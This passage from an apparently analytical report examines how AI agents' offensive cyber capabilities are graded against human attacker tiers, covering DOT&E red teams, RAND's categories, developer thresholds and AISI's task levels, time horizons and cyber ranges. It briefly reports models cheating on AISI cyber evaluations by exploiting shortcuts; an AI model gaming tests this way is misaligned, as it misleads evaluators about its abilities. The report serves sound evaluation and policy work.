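The rules of exercises held teams back further. Commanders use exercises to train thousands of people and don't want a red team to disrupt that training early on. Organisers therefore seldom allowed attacks with effects realistic enough to strain leaders, operators and defenders, and they put training objectives ahead of representing the threat accurately. DOT&E reviewed ten years of such exercises and concluded that the pressure from the simulated adversary in most of them was "well below" what should be expected from an advanced attacker. It had little data on whether forces could keep fighting under an advanced attack.

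Experienced operators were leaving for companies that paid more and let them work from home, and too few of the "master-level" operators needed to play advanced attackers remained. DOT&E recommended better pay, faster hiring and more automation of tests. Training was already a problem in 2020, when *Capture-the-Flag*, a paper by Cooper and Harris from a Navy training centre, described many obstacles to keeping test red teams ready and considered capture-the-flag contests as a way to help. Such contests can improve operators' skill without giving a team the extra months on a network that it may also need.

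For its hardest work, DOT&E brought in specialists it called "advanced cyber operators". In 2022 they came from national laboratories, universities and industry as well as government red teams, and they helped test the F-35 and F-22 fighters and a new nuclear missile system. They probably imitated a state attacker better than a typical red team could. But the result is harder to attribute to any one team, because the specialists and the certified team worked together.

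DOT&E reported that commands were making their exercises more realistic in fiscal 2023. Indo-Pacific Command led the change by turning training exercises into rehearsals of actual missions. Red teams could play more advanced adversaries in selected events, but the demand for realism meant the department needed more red team resources. The 2024 instruction requires the department's components to report every year which requests for red teams they could not meet.

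### After the 2025 cuts

The office was still concerned about resources in January 2025, when its annual report found that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against new technologies, including cyberattacks, according to *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025).

Later that year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office itself. Congress's auditors examined the effects between January and June 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). They found that the smaller staff left the office less able to oversee tests, according to Legis1 (2026), a site that covers Congress. The office had 173 weapons programs on its oversight list in May 2025, and 90 came off after the order. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided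 that it no longer needed to oversee the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office also developed gaps in expertise in fields such as electronic warfare.

These cuts shrank the test office that oversees the red teams. Most of the teams belong to the military services and agencies, so the cuts don't make them less skilled. But the office approves the stand-ins for threats and runs the assessments that documented the gap. With fewer specialists, it may be less likely to notice when a team portrays a state attacker poorly.

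The fiscal 2026 budget ends funding for the Army Acquisition Red Team, according to *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary on the government spending tracker HigherGov. The team had developed imitations of adversaries' methods and supported the long-running operations that DOT&E wanted more of.

DOT&E sent its newest annual report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), to Congress on March 13. In the introduction, the office asks for significant and sustained investment in test facilities, partly to emulate threats that use AI and other new technology. In the chapter on resources, it calls on the department to recruit, train and keep people skilled in cyber operations. The Cyber Assessment Program is still running, but DOT&E had too little data to evaluate how well the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the department's effort to build an integrated set of cyber capabilities,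 would withstand a cyberattack.

### Why modest attacks still succeed

The Defense Science Board found in 2013 that small, hurried teams could badly disrupt exercises. This may seem to conflict with the reports of a gap, since teams that could stop a mission were perhaps already good enough to stand in for a state.

A more likely explanation is that the targets were weak. In slides from June 2021, Sarah Standard (2021) noted that red teams kept breaking into systems that had authorisation to operate, typically using "low level threat tactics". In her account, developers had come to focus on getting the authorisation by scanning for known flaws and applying standard settings. DOT&E's 2014 procedures had made operational cyber tests a separate requirement to try to keep paper approvals from replacing them. In 2022, relatively simple unconventional attacks, delivered by radio, also caused major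 disruption to missions.

A red team that breaks into a poorly defended network hasn't shown what it could do against a well-defended one. The same DOT&E chapter reports that at least two military commands had since strengthened their headquarters networks so much that red teams couldn't break in or, when given access, couldn't move around. Elsewhere, teams still routinely got past the outer defenses. The office found that, over the decade, networks had become better at resisting low- and mid-level attackers.

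The team's success rate therefore depends on the year and the network as well as the team. A mid-tier team that beat most networks in 2013 might have failed at those two headquarters in 2022 without losing any skill. A state might also have failed there, or it might have tried again with a spy and a better exploit and succeeded. We can't tell which from the red teams' failure, because nobody with a state's resources took the same test.

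The quality of the red team matters more now that the tests have greater influence on procurement. A newer manual on testing during development ties a system's cyber performance directly to decisions about production and fielding, according to ExecutiveGov. If the red team is weak, a vulnerable system could do well in the test and the department could put it into production.

### Red teams as fixed points on a scale

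A scale for grading AI agents would need fixed reference points, and red teams are an obvious candidate because they are paid to imitate particular attackers. If an agent did as well as a red team playing a Tier IV attacker against the same network, an evaluator might want to put the agent in Tier IV.

The certificate alone can't support this, because it shows that the NSA and Cyber Command trust the team to imitate attackers safely, not which attackers it imitates well. The case is stronger for the lower and middle tiers. Public tools and known flaws are easy to obtain, a two-week exercise is less of a handicap when the real attacker is also in a hurry, and DOT&E's complaints are mostly about advanced adversaries. With a validated threat and a careful record, a red team could be a reasonable reference point for those tiers.

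Human red teams portray the top tier of attackers poorly. Exercise controllers can use a white card to stipulate that a ship's new radio arrived with a hidden flaw, the work of a Tier V attacker on the Defense Science Board's scale, but the team that uses the flaw hasn't shown that it could plant one. An agent that beat this team would have beaten the team's portrayal of a state attacker, which DOT&E considers much weaker than a real one.

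The restrictions can also affect people and agents differently. Suppose Heron and a red team each spend ten days on the ship's network and get equally far. Heron works without sleep and may have tried everything it knows by the second day, while the people had only begun to learn how the crew works. With seven months, the team might reach the navigation system while Heron remained stuck, or Heron might use the extra time well too. The ten-day result therefore can't show that Heron matches the foreign navy whose hackers the team was playing.

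To use a past test as a reference point, an evaluator would need the comparison between the team and the real attacker, the team's time, tools and rules, and a list of the steps that white cards replaced. A log of the team's actions would be just as important. In 2022 red teams were still recording their actions by hand, and DOT&E had set up a group to automate the work. Without the log, an evaluator may know that the team reached the navigation system but not what steps it had to take to get there, or which of those steps an agent has completed.

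## Proposals to rate AI by its human equivalent

Most published proposals grade an AI agent against a written description of an attacker, though a red team that has attacked the same network is another possible reference point. Some describe an attacker that the AI would equal, and others describe a person who would use the AI. A headline could report either as "AI reaches the level of a criminal gang", although only the first is a claim about the AI alone.

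### Categories written for thieves

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND set out to help AI companies stop anyone from stealing a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It sorted attacks into five operational capacity categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts, including experienced hackers' completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts, often by one person |
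| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The categories differ in staff, expertise, equipment, money and time. An OC2 operation is roughly what one person proficient in information security could do in a few weeks, with up to $10,000 and their own equipment. An OC5 operation is comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. They spend years on it, with up to $1 billion for that operation alone and access that a state has built up over decades.

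These grades apply to operations, and one organisation can run operations of different grades. The extortion crew that broke into the port has nine members and spent five months and at least $40,000 on the attack. All three figures are well beyond OC2, so the attack is OC3. If the same crew spent an afternoon sending infected attachments to random addresses, that operation would be OC2, the grade RAND gives to untargeted attacks by capable groups.

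OC3 includes both skilled ransomware gangs that have no password and disgruntled employees who may be dangerous only because they have one. RAND scored the feasibility of each type of attack for the most capable attacker in the category. The OC3 scores therefore combine the gangs' skill with the employees' access, and may not describe any actual attacker.

The line between OC3 and OC4 is clearer. RAND judged eight types of attack probably infeasible for the bottom three categories but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its experts agreed much less about the top two categories than about the others. Many of them said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a scale based on detected operations would underestimate states.

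An evaluator could use RAND's budgets to grade an AI agent, for example by spending $10,000 on computation and checking whether the agent achieves what the lone professional could. Budgets are less informative at the top of the scale, because states reuse exploits and infrastructure and can run another operation for far less than a newcomer could. An AI agent has a similar advantage because its developer has already paid for the training.

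### Five tiers of people who use AI

Anterola and colleagues adapted these categories into attacker tiers AT1 to AT5, which describe people who use AI to attack others. They then estimated the uplift for each tier from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, on the assumption that anyone could buy access to it. For each type of attack they multiplied four numbers:

extra harm = q × N × P × H

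N is the number of attempts a year without AI, and q is the extra attempts that AI makes possible, as a fraction of N. P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and H is the loss from each success. For ransomware against large companies, an AT3 attack, this gives 0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Adding up the types of attack in each tier gives:

| Tier | Attacks | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Extra harm per year |
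|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, common malware | 10% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
| AT2 | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 17–20% | 20–30% | $23.3 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 50% | 60% | $18.0 billion |
| AT4 | Unknown flaws used on hardened targets, supply-chain attacks | 10–20% | 1% | $0.24 billion |
| AT5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole nation | 10% | 0.1–0.2% | $0.01 billion |

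The estimates assume, rather than show, that AI helps criminals a great deal and states hardly at all. They are based on the premise that a model like Mythos would not much help operations that need rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent. The tiny success rates for AT4 and AT5 are for newcomers who try attacks beyond their ability because they have AI, while the states' own success rate does not change.

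If the model instead assumed that AI raised the success rate of existing AT5 attacks from 10% to 12%, with no extra attempts, its estimate of added harm would be $6 billion a year, hundreds of times the figure in the table. Anterola and colleagues rate better evidence on the top two tiers as a low priority because those tiers contribute so little harm, but the model shows so little harm there partly because of its original assumption.

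The authors acknowledge that the other figures are weak, since nearly all are their own estimates. They chose the figures for attacks without AI so that the total would match an outside estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime losses, though the true amount might be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% for AT3 does come from a test, in which Mythos completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts. That is higher than the 50% for human attackers, but it does not establish a campaign match with ransomware gangs, because nobody measured the 50% and the range is not a company with staff trying to stop the attack.

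The paper also gives a second estimate for AT3. It multiplies success rates for each phase of an attack, taken from Barrett and colleagues' 2025 work on ransomware, and gets 8.4% instead of 60%. It does not resolve the difference. At 8.4%, the extra harm from AT3 would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the AI-assisted attempts would do far worse than the attackers already in the model.

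Anterola and colleagues propose triggers for safeguards that do not refer to the human tiers. The lowest is a completion rate on the range that is distinguishable from zero, and higher ones cover finding flaws and breaking into hardened targets without help. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough. For example, one completion in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

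### Six ratings for one attacker

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, does without a single tier. An evaluator rates the attacker separately on six attributes, here in shortened form:

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Prompts existing services | Runs own copy of a model | Builds systems around models | Alters a model's weights | Makes breakthroughs |
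| Knowledge of the field | None | Can follow instructions | Can plan an approach | Works and solves problems alone | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster | 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, institutional memory |
| Infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted or institutional access | Own purpose-built equipment | Large, lasting facilities | (no fifth level) |
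| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–50,000 | $50,000–1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

The port crew might rate 1 for skill with AI, if it only uses a chatbot, and 4 for knowledge of hacking. It would get 2 for organisation, infrastructure and money, and 4 for time. Renting Heron, the invented agent from the port example, would not change these ratings, because they describe what the crew brings to the attack. A test would then measure what the AI adds, so the taxonomy is a tool for measuring uplift. Rating Heron itself on skill with AI would make little sense.

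Zhang based some of the boundaries on records of real attacks. The money levels come mainly from the costs of terrorist plots, including 40 in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time levels draw on how long intruders stay in a network before somebody notices them, a median of 14 days in 2025. That leaves out the time spent preparing, and Zhang treats it as a rough guide.

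The scale's top ratings cover attackers of very different sizes. A ransomware business with 120 employees that spends $12 million over eight months gets the highest rating for organisation, money and time, as does the 1,000-person, $1 billion operation in OC5. An evaluator interested in state attackers would need extra levels.

The levels may also be hard to apply consistently. Zhang puts a radicalised biologist at level 2, though the biologist has little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots, which fits level 1. A small criminal group that rents its infrastructure is rated level 3, which is meant for attackers who own their infrastructure. Zhang checked the taxonomy against 13 published criteria for a good classification, but having several evaluators rate the same attackers separately would be a better test of whether it works.

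Zhang wants developers to publish these profiles in their safety policies before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results. For each new model, the developer would explain how its tests fit the profile. A test for the small criminal group might run over several sessions and focus on researching victims, the part the group needs help with. An outside body would check that the developer had tested as planned.

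### Agents that match an organisation

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon et al., 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the most direct comparison between AI and an organisation of attackers. It considers what might happen if AI systems could run cyber operations by themselves. The report defines such agents as able to run campaigns from start to finish, without meaningful human direction, about as well as the best criminal hackers or "state-affiliated threat actors" can now.

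The IAPS definition is a campaign match because the tactics it expects, which include setting up infrastructure, collecting passwords and avoiding detection, are closer to what the port crew did over five months than to Heron's puzzles. Puzzle scores could not establish that an agent meets the definition, even on tests graded by human skill, such as the UK AI Security Institute's four-level tests.

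The "or" in the definition joins two very different levels of capability. Top criminal groups are OC3, while a state's hackers may be running OC4 or OC5 operations, and RAND's eight types of attack lie between them. An article by the authors' colleagues on Just Security, a site about law and security policy, sets the level slightly differently, describing agents at the level of "sophisticated criminal groups" and possibly intelligence services. Under either version, an agent could qualify by matching criminal groups without being able to do what a leading intelligence service does. Defenders told only that such an agent exists would not know which level it had reached.

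### What the developers' thresholds compare

AI developers have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, and most have published thresholds for cyberattacks. The three best-known developers do not mention human attackers in the thresholds themselves.

OpenAI's 2025 framework, the version that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, has two levels. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets given only a high-level desired goal". Zhang found the terms "professional hackers" and "unilateral actors" elsewhere in the framework, but neither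 definition uses them as a standard.

OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at Critical in September 2026. Under the 2025 wording, either condition is enough for that grade, so the label alone doesn't show which one a model has met. It also doesn't place the model in a human tier. The Defense Science Board expected only attackers in its middle tiers and above to find unknown flaws in hardened systems, but a model can meet the first condition without patience, money or spies.

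Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one cyber level, for a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold doesn't specify who receives the uplift, although Zhang found the phrase "well-resourced state actors" in the framework's discussion of cyberattacks. The company also uses OC3 for roughly its original purpose, arguing that the people who would gain most from AI help with biological or chemical weapons probably lack an OC3 group's ability to steal a model.

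Anthropic had no cyber threshold in July 2026. An earlier version of its policy described a model that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but said the exact threshold was unclear. The company dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. That model had completed the 32-step range in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, and Anterola and colleagues note that it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic still kept Mythos from public release because of concerns about cyberattacks. A company can therefore act without a threshold, but outsiders can't check its decision against a rule.

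Other developers do mention people in their thresholds:

| Developer | Person or team in the threshold | What the AI would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks | Finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them |
| Microsoft, High | Low-to-medium-skilled attacker | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled attacker, or a well-resourced expert | Exploiting major flaws, or new strategies against hardened targets |
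| Magic | Talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computation | A substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |
| Meta | Expert teams who would need a month or more | Finding and exploiting flaws for much less money or time |

Amazon, Microsoft and Magic describe the person who would use the model, so their thresholds concern uplift. To test Amazon's threshold properly, a company would need to compare how moderately skilled people perform with and without the model. Magic's description is the most complete, specifying a skill level, a time and a budget. However, the student it describes is an unusual attacker, with the same staffing as an OC2 operation but a hundred times the budget.

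Meta uses people to measure difficulty instead. A flaw counts if experts would take a month to find it, regardless of who is using the AI. In its 2025 framework, Meta also judged whether a model might break into a well-protected company from start to finish by looking for the ability to solve complex capture-the-flag challenges "at the level of a professional cyber expert". Meta called this an enabling capability, which is reasonable if it means a skill that the attack requires. But as with Heron at the port, the skill isn't enough by itself.

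Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticise developers for vague terms such as "meaningful" uplift and point out that thresholds often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. A developer could test a model with novices, find no serious attack, and miss what an expert could do with it. Zhang raises a similar problem with automated tests, where the number of tries a model gets should depend on the imagined attacker's time and money, but a label like "low-skilled" doesn't specify either.

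Most developers worry about weaker attackers becoming stronger. The Frontier Model Forum notes that their frameworks generally don't consider how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI. These groups may gain less from AI at first, but they can do the most harm. This omission matters to defense planners because the Joint Staff expects most weapons requirements to fall in the top three of its five levels.

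### Why compare AI with people at all

RAND wanted developers and policymakers to have a shared language for threats and defenses. An official who doesn't know what a 32-step range is still has some idea of what a criminal syndicate can do. RAND also argued that organisations setting their own security requirements without a common reference can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what is secure enough. Those differences may be less tolerable when a theft would endanger everyone else than when a company risks only its own money.

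Some frameworks already match defenses to the type of attacker. RAND paired its five categories with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations of the corresponding category. To reach SL2, for example, a company keeps its model weights only on servers, not on employees' own machines, and has outsiders review its security. A later RAND report uses the same five categories to set protection for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. If an evaluator could show that an agent was equivalent to an OC3 attacker, a company could start from an existing list of defenses.

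The list would help only if the agent attacked the way OC3 attackers do. An agent graded OC3 for its puzzle scores might fail against SL2 defenses because it is too easy to detect. Or it might get past SL3 defenses by trying thousands of routes at once, which no syndicate has the staff to do.

People also provide a baseline that doesn't change with every new model. Jackson and colleagues warn that many developers compare a new model with earlier AI systems, so a series of small steps can make a large risk seem normal. Suppose each model raises a novice's success rate by a fifth over the previous one, and the developer considers each rise too small to matter. After five models the rate is about two and a half times what it was (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). A comparison with a novice working without AI would show the whole increase. The baseline has to exclude AI because attackers of every tier now have access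 to these models.

Zhang's main reason for rating AI by its human equivalent is to make test results comparable. Two companies may both report that their model gives "no significant uplift" even though one tested graduate students and the other tested professionals. A common way of describing attackers would make this difference visible, even if the companies disagree on which attacker matters most.

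These proposals would be most useful to defense planners if they used the planners' own scales. Anterola and colleagues adapted their scale from RAND's, and Zhang combined RAND's with research on terrorism, biological weapons and cybercrime. Neither used the Defense Science Board's tiers or the Joint Staff's levels. The developers' thresholds and the IAPS definition don't refer to them either.

A planner would therefore have to convert an agent's OC3 grade before using it to choose a system's attacker. Equating OC3 with the Joint Staff's level 3 would be a mistake, because the Joint Staff reserves that level for attackers "at nation-state level". The port crew is OC3 but only level 2. A richer and more persistent criminal group, also OC3, might belong in level 3. A disgruntled clerk with a password fits none of the Joint Staff's levels well.

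## AI results on tests graded by human skill and human time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models since November 2023, grades its hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them and estimates how long each would take an expert. Neither measure refers to types of attacker, such as gangs or states, so a planner who wants to compare the results with attacker tiers has to work out how they correspond.

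### Four levels of experience

AISI's short tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles in fields such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each task has one of four levels. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these ranges for a set of 70 tasks:

| Level | Who could typically solve it | Tasks |
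|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The definition of an apprentice has changed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) defined an apprentice as someone with less than a year of experience. Nothing suggests that the tasks changed, but readers could understand "apprentice-level" differently depending on which document they have seen.

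A task's level is a judgement about the skill and experience that a person would need. AISI gives the ranges but doesn't say who judged each task or how often people at each level succeed. AISI timed experts on some of the tasks, but an expert's time can't show that someone with two years' experience would have failed. To confirm that a task is expert-level, AISI would need less experienced people to try it too.

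The Trends Report states in a heading that models "perform cyber tasks as well as technical non-experts". Testing that claim requires the human success rate as well as the model's. A model that solves half of the apprentice tasks is nearly equal to real apprentices if they solve 55% of them, but far behind if they solve 95%.

Years of experience also correspond only loosely to tiers. Someone with 12 years in security might work for a bank, a ransomware gang or an intelligence service. A high score on expert tasks is therefore evidence that an AI agent matches experienced individuals on those tasks, but it covers only the skill part of a tier's definition.

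### Scores by level since 2023

AISI plots each score against the model's release date, and includes models released before the institute was founded. The first five rows below come from the Trends Report, and the last row comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

| Model released | Result |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Models begin to average above 20% on non-expert tasks |
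| Late 2023 | Below 9% on apprentice tasks |
| Late 2024 | Models begin to average above 20% on apprentice tasks |
| April–June 2025 | A model completes an expert task for the first time |
| July–September 2025 | The best models average 50% on apprentice tasks |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview averages 73% on expert tasks |

In the Mythos evaluation, AISI averaged ten runs on the non-expert and apprentice tasks for models up to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, and five runs for later models. Each of these runs could use up to 2.5 million tokens. On the practitioner and expert tasks, models released since August 2025 got five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos's 73% is therefore not directly comparable with the 50% that models reached on apprentice tasks in 2025, because Mythos could use up to 20 times as many tokens per run.

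There are also few expert tasks. In the 70-task set, each one is worth 12.5 percentage points, so swapping one or two could noticeably change a model's average.

Models that anyone can download are a few months behind closed ones. AISI gave GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model at the time of testing, five attempts at each of the 70 tasks with the 2.5-million-token limit. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

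GPT-6 Astra is the newest model with published results on a large set of hacking challenges. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, which used 226 challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the challenges are grouped by predicted difficulty rather than by level of human experience, so the results don't show whether Astra matches a practitioner or an expert.

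Cheating may make all of these scores harder to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the hidden string through a shortcut the puzzle's designer overlooked hasn't shown the skill on which the task's level was based, though it may have shown ingenuity. Evaluators have to read records of the model's actions to tell whether it solved a task this way.

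### How the token limit changes a score

AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual and found that those released since November 2025 used the extra tokens effectively. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on AISI's tasks by about the same number of percentage points.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the pattern continued, the model would succeed about 35% of the time with 100 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

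McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare testing a model on a tight token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They argue that evaluators need results from large budgets, to show what a well-resourced attacker could do with a model, and from small ones, to show what it offers someone with little money.

Even when a model needs the larger budget to solve an expert task, a low-tier attacker can easily afford it. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. RAND allows $10,000 for a lone professional's OC2 operation, which would pay for about a thousand average runs.

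Test results also depend on the software around the model. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's prompts and tools, which raised its success rate on a set of development tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. An attacker who put in similar work might get more from a model than its published score suggests.

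In McFadyen and colleagues' data on 71 of AISI's puzzles, the testers told each model whether it had completed the task, but not whether it was getting closer. Websites for human contests also accept or reject answers. But an intruder in a real company often has to work out whether it has found the file it wanted.

### From human hours to a time horizon

A time horizon puts tasks on a continuous scale of human working time instead of sorting them into four levels. AISI borrowed the method from METR, a research non-profit that uses it mainly for software tasks. It works as follows:

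1. Estimate how long each task takes a human expert.
2. Run the model several times on every task, with the same token limit.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
5. Do the same for the best models of each period, and fit an exponential trend to their horizons.

The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve, as in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If success depends on the logarithm of the human time t, the curve is:

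P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% horizon and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

Suppose Heron has a 50% horizon of three hours. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 45 minutes, if b is 1, and half of it, or 90 minutes, if b is 2. Two evaluators could therefore report horizons for the same agent that differ by a factor of four because one required a higher success rate.

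AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits this estimate to tasks like those in AISI's own set.

AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

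Errors in the human times affect the horizon and the trend differently. If the experts' guesses were all twice the true time, every model's horizon would be twice its true value, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the experts were right about one-hour tasks but guessed eight hours for tasks that really take four, an apparent rise in the horizon from one hour to eight (three doublings) would really be a rise from one to four (two doublings). The true doubling time would then be 50% longer than the published one. The trend therefore depends most on the long tasks, which have the least evidence behind them.

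AISI's estimates of the doubling time have fallen:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Different starting dates may explain part of the difference. In the Trends Report, the 8-month figure covers a rise from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The newer figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend on one unusual release.

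Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The tasks were too easy to show where either model would start to fail.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, which shortens the doubling time by over a third. But the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. A safer conclusion is that the best models can solve most tasks of this kind up to the length that AISI can test.

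A horizon is also an average over very different kinds of tasks. AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. An 80% success rate might mean that Heron has an 80% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves four kinds of task and never solves a fifth. Running it again after a failure would help only in the first case. An attacker planning a campaign would want to know which case applied, especially if the campaign required the fifth kind of task.

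### Horizons based on timed professionals

Another series of estimates began with poorer human data. In June 2025, Sean Peters combined five sets of hacking tasks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, which was doubling about every five months (Peters 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*). AISI's mid-2025 figure at the same success rate was over an hour.

Much of that gap may come from how Peters measured human time. He took many of the times from "first bloods" in hacking contests, which are the times of the fastest teams. A reader who responded to *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) pointed out that a typical expert would take longer, and Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason his horizons were so short. If the winners were ten times as fast as a typical expert, a task that takes the typical expert an hour would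 be recorded as taking six minutes. Peters also gave the models only one attempt at each task.

Peters's work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, a non-profit group whose newer study is instead "grounded in a human expert study with 10 professional security practitioners" (Peters, in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*). With a budget of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, had a 50% chance of solving tasks that take human experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that models had a 50% chance of solving had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024.

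Two groups using different tasks and different experts both found that progress had sped up to a doubling every five or six months or less, which makes the trend more believable than either estimate would alone. The three-hour horizon is less certain, because ten people are a small sample and security professionals vary greatly in speed. Even a perfectly measured horizon would show only that an agent can do a few hours of an expert's work at a time.

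### The 32-step range and the industrial range

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether models can link such pieces of work together. Its main range, "The Last Ones", is the corporate network in Anterola and colleagues' paper, with about 20 machines on four subnets. The 32-step attack runs from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Attempts completed | Average steps |
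|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI recorded three completions for GPT-5.5, one more than Anterola and colleagues reported. The results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, come from a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reported that four publicly released closed models had completed the range by then, the two best in six and seven of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

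A model's name isn't enough to identify what an evaluator tested. Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later state of the same model, and the number of completions doubled. Anyone grading Mythos Preview would have to specify which checkpoint they tested.

Averages can also hide large differences between attempts. The first version of Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. It completed all 32 steps and took over the network in three of them, which means it averaged about 18 steps in the other seven, a little past halfway.

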